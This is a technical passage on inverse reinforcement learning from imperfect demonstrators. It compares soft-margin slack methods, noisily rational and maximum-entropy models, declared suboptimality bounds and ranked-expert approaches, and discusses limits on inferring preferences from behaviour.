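Changing the penalty can show how much the inferred weights depend on the selection rule. Chan and colleagues report that the most common way to choose among feasible parameters in inverse optimisation is to minimise the distance from a prior guess. The soft-margin program can do the same if ½‖w‖² is replaced with ½‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the guess. A feature that never differs between options then keeps its guessed weight. Refitting with several guesses shows which weights depend on the guess and which depend on the data.

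*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* recommends describing the remaining ambiguity instead of adding assumptions until one reward is left. In the five-decision example, if the researcher accepts any reward with total slack of at most 2, which allows for one slip, both (1, 0) and (1, 4) qualify. A kilometre of canal is better than a kilometre of market street under only one of them, so the record does not settle whether the canal is better.

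### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical results for margin methods mostly concern errors in the transition probabilities. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Komanduru and Honorio, analyses a program with hard margins that minimises

Σ |R(s)|, subject to a lead of at least 1 for every demonstrated action.

The policy is known and optimal, the reward depends only on the state, and the program estimates the transitions from samples.

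The guarantee requires strict separation, which means that some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 must put every demonstrated action ahead by at least β > 0. If the best possible reward leaves a tie, any estimation error, however small, can turn the tie into a contradiction, so no finite sample is enough for the guarantee.

For state-only rewards, each feature difference Δ has one entry per state. Suppose each estimated entry is within ε of its true value. An action that leads by 1 under the estimated transitions then leads by at least 1 − ε Σ|R(s)| under the true ones. Because a separating reward exists, the solution's Σ|R(s)| is at most 1/(β − ε), so the true lead is nonnegative if ε ≤ β/2.

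With n states, k actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the sufficient number of samples is

64/(αβ²) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × ln(4nk/δ),

where α is the lowest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. For five states, five actions, γ = 0.1, β = 0.0032, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 710 million. Raising γ to 0.9 multiplies it by about 71,000.

In experiments on 30 random problems of this size, also with γ = 0.1, the method succeeded almost every time once it had enough samples. Ng and Russell's program did much worse, perhaps because its constraints allow ties. Success meant that the demonstrated policy was optimal under the true transitions, not that the inferred reward matched the true one.

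*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to n log n. The sample size in their earlier guarantee grows roughly as n² log(nk), so the number actually needed could be much lower. The lower bound also assumes an optimal demonstrator.

When β is unknown, the 2019 paper also checks that Σ|R(s)| is far below 1/ε. The same inequality extends to a soft margin. If ε = 0.05 and the absolute rewards add up to 4, estimation error can change a lead by at most 0.2. The demonstrated action is therefore still better under the true transitions in any comparison with a slack below 0.8, and the alternative is still better in any with a slack above 1.2. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the researcher cannot tell which action is better and needs more transition data.

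Metelli and colleagues show by example how a fixed margin can fail when the transitions are slightly wrong. An agent chooses once between two actions and then stays in a good or a bad state until step H. The demonstrated action reaches the good state with probability ½ + ε, and the alternative with probability ½. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

The largest possible lead for the demonstrated action is 2 + 2ε(H − 1). The 2 comes from an immediate reward of 1 against −1, and the rest comes from the action's better chance of reaching the good state. With ε = 0.01 and H = 101, this maximum is 4. If the estimated probability of the good state is ½ for both actions, the lead is at most 2, so no reward is feasible if the program requires a margin of 4.

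Allowing slack would give the program a solution with a slack of 2, even though the demonstrator made no mistake. The example depends on the limits on the reward, because without them, doubling the immediate rewards would restore the margin. The soft-margin program has no such limits, but its ½‖w‖² term penalizes larger rewards, so slack can appear there too when the demonstrator has made no mistake.

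Making the reward depend only on the state creates a similar problem. If the demonstrated action reaches the good state with probability 0.501 but that probability is estimated as 0.499, every feasible reward function gives the bad state at least as much reward as the good one.

Metelli and colleagues prove that, without such restrictions, small errors in the transitions change the feasible reward set only slightly. Over ten steps, if the errors in the next-state probabilities total at most 0.01 for each action, every reward in the original set is within 0.18, in every entry, of some reward in the changed set, and vice versa.

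This guarantee also depends heavily on the demonstrator being optimal. Under their formula, an action is optimal if the demonstrator ever takes it, however rarely. A single mistake on the first of the ten steps raises the bound from 0.18 to at least 1.82, and any two permitted rewards differ by at most 2 anyway. By contrast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives each demonstrator an allowance for suboptimality, so its feasible reward set can include rewards under which the demonstrator made mistakes.

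## Other ways to model an imperfect demonstrator

The soft-margin program allows for mistakes but does not model how they happen. A unit of slack adds C to the objective whether the demonstrator was distracted, unskilled or biased. Other methods model the imperfection explicitly, and can therefore infer a different reward from the same mistake.

| Approach | Assumption | What a mistake contributes | When it fails |
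|---|---|---|---|
| Slack variables | One reward fits most choices | A pull on the weights, capped at C times its feature difference | Mistakes are large or keep recurring |
| Noisily rational model | Costly errors are rarer than cheap ones | Evidence that the preference is weak | Errors do not depend on the stakes |
| Declared bound | The demonstrator's loss is below a known limit | An upper limit on what the mistake cost | The limit is false, or too loose to exclude much |
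| Ranked demonstrators | The order of skill is known | Evidence of what to avoid | The ranking is wrong |
| Estimated expertise | Each demonstrator has a personal bias and noise level | Evidence about that person's bias | All the demonstrators share the bias |

### Frequency as strength of preference

A noisily rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). The precision β is high for a careful demonstrator and zero for one who chooses at random. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the better of two actions 73% of the time if its Q-value is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

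In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu derive this rule from misjudged rewards. Their demonstrator adds a fresh random error to the value of each action whenever she chooses, then takes the action that looks best. The exponential rule follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. The derivation does not cover a cyclist who overlooks the same badly signed turning every evening, because her error is the same each time.

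For two actions, fitting this model with β = 1 means replacing the hinge loss with the logarithmic loss, log(1 + exp(−w·Δ)). Suppose a junction has two roads, and the weights can set the gap in value between them freely. Without a penalty on the weights, the two losses give these gaps:

| Share of evenings on the more common road | Gap from hinge loss | Gap from logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.20 |
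| 70% | 1 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 |

Minimizing the hinge loss shows which road the demonstrator prefers, but it doesn't widen the reward gap between the roads beyond the margin. With the logarithmic loss, the gap equals the log-odds of her choices, so choosing a road more often counts as preferring it more strongly.

A penalty on the weights weakens this contrast, because it makes the soft-margin weight depend on frequency below the margin. If a single feature separates the roads with Δ = 1, the weight after N decisions is CN(2p − 1), where p is the share of the more common road, until it reaches 1 and stays there. When C is small enough to keep both weights below 1, a share of 90% gives twice the weight of a share of 70%.

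Whether the frequency of her errors should affect the inferred rewards depends on why she errs. Suppose she takes the canal path rather than the road on 90% of evenings, and the market street rather than the road on 70%. The logarithmic loss gives the canal path a reward 1.35 higher than the market street's, so the model predicts that she would choose it over the market street 79% of the time. The hinge loss puts both exactly 1 above the road and predicts no preference between them. The probability model is right to give the market street a lower reward if she errs more often there because less is at stake, but wrong if the turning is just badly signed.

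A single large mistake has much the same effect under both losses. Under the logarithmic loss, a comparison's influence is C times the probability the model gives the action the rider did not take, so it never exceeds C. On the earlier ride with four correct turnings and one missed path of six canal stretches, the soft-margin program returned a canal weight of −0.26. The noisily rational model with β = 1 and no penalty returns −0.07, which is just as misleading if the rider was distracted.

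A model in which the chance of a lapse doesn't depend on the stakes handles this ride better. If she chooses at random one time in five and otherwise follows the exponential rule, the probability of missing the path cannot fall below 0.1, however much the path was worth. A large positive canal weight then gives the record a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066, about twice the 0.031 that a zero weight gives. However, this model makes the objective nonconvex, as the truncated hinge does.

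Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. If the prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance C, the most probable weights minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−w·Δ)). The penalty weight C then expresses how large the analyst expected the reward weights to be, a meaning it does not have in the slack formulation. The full distribution also shows how uncertain each weight remains after the demonstrations. In the five-decision example, only the missed turning involves the market street, so the distribution for that weight stays close to the prior, whereas the soft-margin program gives 0.5 at C = 1 with no measure of uncertainty.

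### Probabilities for whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to complete routes:

P(route) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where f is the route's feature total and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all the distributions over routes with the same average features as the demonstrations, this one has the most entropy, meaning that it adds no further preference between routes. This resolves the ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's method. When actions have random results, the published algorithm relies on an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

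Training resembles maximum margin planning, except that each update compares the demonstrated feature totals with the average over all routes, weighted by their current probabilities, instead of with the strongest rival alone. On the five-junction ride, the demonstrated totals match this average when the model takes the canal path with probability 0.8 at each junction, which requires w = 1.71. The model reproduces her error rate, but a planner that maximises the learned reward takes the canal path at every junction.

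Applying the rule to whole routes can give different probabilities from applying it to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues describe a map on which one road leads straight to the destination and the other forks into two routes there. If all three routes are equally good, the route model gives each one third, while the action model gives the direct road one half and the other two routes one quarter each.

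Now suppose drivers do use each route a third of the time. The action model rates the forked road higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69, because two thirds of drivers take it. The soft-margin program with one slack per action makes the same kind of error and rates that road higher by 1 if nothing penalises the weights. With one slack per route and equal margins, the program rates the three routes equally.

### Ziebart's objection to maximum margin planning

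Ziebart and colleagues write that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this happens often, because demonstrators are imperfect and planners model only part of what matters to the demonstrators.

Taken literally, the objection applies to a hard margin. But the 2006 program, which Oh's slides set out in full, has a slack variable for every demonstration, so it has a solution for any set of demonstrations. Its defenders can also argue that it was designed for demonstrations that no reward function explains.

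A better objection is that slack can let the program return equal values for all routes. With one slack variable per route and equal margins, this can happen when no route has a majority of the demonstrations, and a majority is unlikely between distant points in a city. Scaling the margin by the number of differing junctions helps where roads soon rejoin, because a majority at each junction is then enough. The probability model needs no majority, and it can also estimate how likely a driver is to use a given street, which a margin method cannot.

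Ziebart and colleagues tested the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded short, circular and noisy trips, then trained on 20% of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips.

| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
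|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant at the 1% level. This is the most direct comparison of margin methods and probability models on imperfect human behaviour, and it favours the probability models. However, it measures how well each method predicts drivers' routes, so a method scores well for predicting a habitual detour. The description of the test omits the margin method's loss function and penalty weight, both of which affect its results.

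In Patel and colleagues' language-model experiment, neither approach clearly outperformed the other. Neither that experiment nor the taxi test varied the number or severity of mistakes, which a fair test of slack would require.

### Bounds declared beforehand

Sometimes the analyst knows roughly how good a demonstrator is. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. They assume one optimal demonstrator and several others, and they declare for each of the others a limit ε on how much less value she collects from any starting state. (The paper writes this limit as ξ, but it is fixed in advance and is not a slack variable.)

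These limits provide information that an optimal demonstrator's choices cannot. Suppose an expert cyclist takes the canal path and a novice takes the road, after which their rides are the same. The expert's choice shows only that the path is at least as good as the road. If the novice loses at most 0.2, the path is better by no more than 0.2. The novice's mistake therefore gives an upper bound on the loss from an action that the expert avoids, whereas a margin constraint gives a lower bound.

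The expected discounted sum of what the novice gives up must stay below her limit. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.2, a novice who gives up the same amount at every step can give up at most 0.02 per step. Poiani and colleagues point out that a novice who behaves exactly like the expert adds no information. A limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more also adds no information, because with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can lose more than that.

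*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the expert. As before, its rewards are non-negative and sum to one. For demonstrator k, let d_k(s,a) be the share of her discounted time that she spends taking action a in state s, and let ε_k be her declared limit. A reward r is feasible if there are values V such that

- V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action
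- (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The first line makes V at least as large as the optimal values, so the second limits each demonstrator's suboptimality gap. One set of values serves for all the demonstrators, and every constraint is linear.

These are almost the constraints of maximum margin planning. Setting the loss to zero in its compact program and fixing each slack at ε_k/(1 − γ) gives the same two lines. However, the analyst chooses ε_k before seeing the data, whereas the optimiser chooses slack variables afterwards. Slack has no upper limit, but any amount of it adds to the objective. A declared bound adds no penalty up to ε_k and allows nothing beyond it.

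In the five-decision example, let the canal and market-street weights, w₁ and w₂, be non-negative and sum to one. Missing the turning then reduces her reward by w₁ − 0.5w₂. If she cares only about the canal, the true loss is 1. A bound of 0.25 on this loss forces w₁ to be at most 0.5, which excludes the true reward, and a bound of 0 forces w₂ to be at least twice w₁. Too low a bound therefore does the same damage as too large a C. If every state-action pair has a separate reward, the analyst also gets no warning, because a constant reward satisfies any set of bounds and so the feasible set is never empty.

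### What the bounds guarantee

The paper's Theorem 3.6 assumes that the declared limits are true. Let d* be the time shares under the truly optimal policy. Under every feasible reward, that policy's suboptimality gap is at most

min [ Σ |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + ε ],

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and all mixtures of them, and ε is the limit of the mixture. The proof takes two steps. A mixture loses no more than the average of its members' limits, because value is linear in time shares. Replacing the mixture with d* changes the value by at most the total difference in time shares, because no reward exceeds 1. For example, a demonstrator who spends 5% of her time on the wrong state-action pairs, with a limit of 0.02, gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12.

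That guarantee requires at least one good demonstrator or a good mixture. Theorem 3.7 replaces this with a coverage condition, which requires that for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude that reward.

A record that includes every correct choice is not enough for this. Suppose two junctions each take up half the riders' time, and the correct turning at each earns ½. One rider turns correctly only at the first junction and the other only at the second, so each collects 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. With limits of 0.25, the reverse reward, which pays ½ for each wrong turning, is also feasible because it too leaves each rider 0.25 short. With three junctions and three riders who each turn wrongly at a different one, reversing the reward doubles every rider's loss, so tight limits exclude the reversed reward.

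Proposition 3.9 compares the bounds with the alternatives. Its example for maximum entropy is a choice between two actions. One demonstrator takes the better action with probability 1 − δ and has a limit of δ, which makes the bound in Theorem 3.6 at most 3δ. Many others always take the worse action and have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. If there are enough of these other demonstrators, the maximum-entropy reward ranks the worse action higher, even if each demonstrator has her own fixed precision.

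Summed slack fails on the same data, because enough bad demonstrators together outweigh the good one, whatever positive penalty weight each of them has. However, the counterexample depends on giving positive precision to demonstrators the analyst has said nothing useful about. Setting their precision to zero would remove them from the fit.

For reward learning from rankings, the proposition uses three actions and four demonstrators. Two demonstrators mostly take the second-best action, one takes the best, and one takes the worst. The first three are all ranked above the fourth but are not compared with one another. Because two of those three mostly take the second-best action, that action gets all the reward.

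### Grid-world and language-model tests

The grid-world experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which demonstrators could use as shortcuts only if they knew about them. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every declared limit was 0.1. The score was the suboptimality gap of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | Gap with 1 demonstrator | Gap with 20 demonstrators |
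|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew about only one portal, none was close to optimal, but the bounds method combined what they each knew. Maximum entropy fitted the demonstrators' average behaviour, and most of them ignored any given portal.

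The bounds cannot fully explain the method's good result. The grid has 2,000 state-action pairs, so the average reward is 0.0005, and a policy's gap can never exceed the largest single reward. A limit of 0.1 therefore excludes only reward functions that assign more than 0.1 to some state-action pair. Among the reward functions that satisfied the bounds, the method chose the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a much worse baseline policy. Maximum entropy used no such baseline, and the experiment did not include a margin method.

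For the language-model test, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. The score was how often the learned model preferred a perfect answer to one with at most one error. The bounds method's score rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 of a constant reward.

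At this scale, the hinge penalty in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the strict limits. The paper also suggests tuning unknown limits by starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. This is much the same decision as choosing C.

### Ranked demonstrators and estimated expertise

Ranking demonstrators is easier than measuring how much reward each one loses. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) sort demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights that separate the feature totals of neighbouring ranks by the widest margins. They argue that demonstrations from experts alone can hide large differences in reward. For example, an expert who avoids both a dull street and a dangerous one doesn't show which is worse.

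Castro and colleagues give each demonstrator a slack variable, which grows when her score falls on the wrong side of her rank's boundary. They suggest removing or re-ranking the demonstrator with the most slack, and report that this greatly improved a route-finding application. On a 16 × 16 grid, their method did at least 20% better than Abbeel and Ng's. They also ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by the share of time they drove without a passenger, but judged the resulting map only by whether it looked plausible. The paper is an unrevised 2011 submission and, according to its preface, would need substantial changes before review.

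In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) give demonstrator i the reward weights w + b_i, where w is shared by all demonstrators and b_i is a personal bias, and fit a separate precision β_i for each. Their method needs neither ranks nor limits. In grid worlds with five demonstrators, the policies it recovered did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy, with the largest gains when the demonstrators were precise but biased.

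The likelihood allows the common weights to be zero, with each person's bias explaining all of her behaviour. In larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise the biases, and the penalty acts much like C. If the penalty is small, real preferences are treated as personal biases, and if it is large, errors become part of the common reward. The method is not guaranteed to recover the true reward, and it cannot distinguish a bias that everyone shares from a common preference.

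### When behaviour cannot separate bias from preference

An impatient cyclist halves the value of a reward for each step she waits. A café worth 4 is right in front of her, and a lake worth 10 is two steps away. She stops at the café every time, because the lake's discounted value is only 0.5² × 10 = 2.5.

An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 gets Δ = (1, −0.81) for the café and the lake. If C is at least 0.6, the soft-margin program returns w = (0.60, −0.49) with no slack. The inferred reward penalises the lake, so a planner using it would send her to the café if both places were equally close. A noisily rational model with the same discount factor would also undervalue the lake. A consistent bias fits the constraints as well as a preference does, so it need not produce slack.

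The analyst might hope that the correct combination of preferences and biases is at least the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that it is not. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Three absurd explanations fit any record perfectly:

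- She is fully rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- She is fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.

One measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits can generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of the behaviour plus a short fixed instruction, so it is about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. A sensible account of someone's goals and weaknesses contains more information than her behaviour does, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex.

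Margin methods allow the fully rational explanation, because a reward of 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the rest never needs slack. They also allow the anti-rational one. Reversing the sign of every feature difference makes the program return −w, with the same slack on every comparison and the same cross-validation curve. The analyst can choose between w and −w only by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer.

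One reply is that the argument holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. In a language where ordinary human planning is short to describe, the sensible explanation might be the simplest, but choosing that language is itself an assumption about people. Another reply is to use more evidence than choices, such as the cyclist's annoyance when she notices a missed turning. People recognise one another's mistakes this way, but it requires assuming that annoyance signals a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this kind can solve the problem, but argue that they cannot be derived from behaviour and simplicity.

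One practical response is to learn the demonstrator's bias from tasks where the reward is known, or to assume that she is close to optimal and learn how she deviates from optimal behavior. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried both in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong one, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a learnable approximation outweighed this gain. With slack variables, one could similarly choose C on tasks with known rewards, though Hussenot and colleagues found that settings tuned this way can transfer badly.

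### How wrong a behaviour model can be

Skalse and Abate ask the narrower question of when the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if the analyst assumes a different model from the one the demonstrator follows.

The noisily rational model for single actions does well by this test. It gives the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most probable actions are always the optimal ones, whatever the exact probabilities. The fitted action values rise with the observed probabilities, so the most common action gets the highest value. This assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every state-action pair.

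For a single choice between two actions, the hinge loss has the same tolerance, because the better action only has to appear in a majority of the demonstrations. With three or more actions the hinge loss can fail, as it did when the routes had shares of 45, 40 and 15 per cent and the first two came out tied, whereas the logarithmic loss would not have tied them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust in general to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, no matter how accurate the rest of the model is. The impatient cyclist is an example, and replacing slack with a probability model would not help her analyst.

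Small errors can matter as well. If the canal is worth 0.001 more than the road, a noisily rational rider with β = 1 takes the canal 50.025% of the time. If it is worth 0.001 less, the rider takes it 49.975% of the time, so opposite preferences produce nearly identical behaviour. The logarithmic loss gives gaps of 0.001 and −0.001, which at least reflect how weak the evidence is, whereas the hinge loss without a penalty on the weights gives gaps of 1 and −1.
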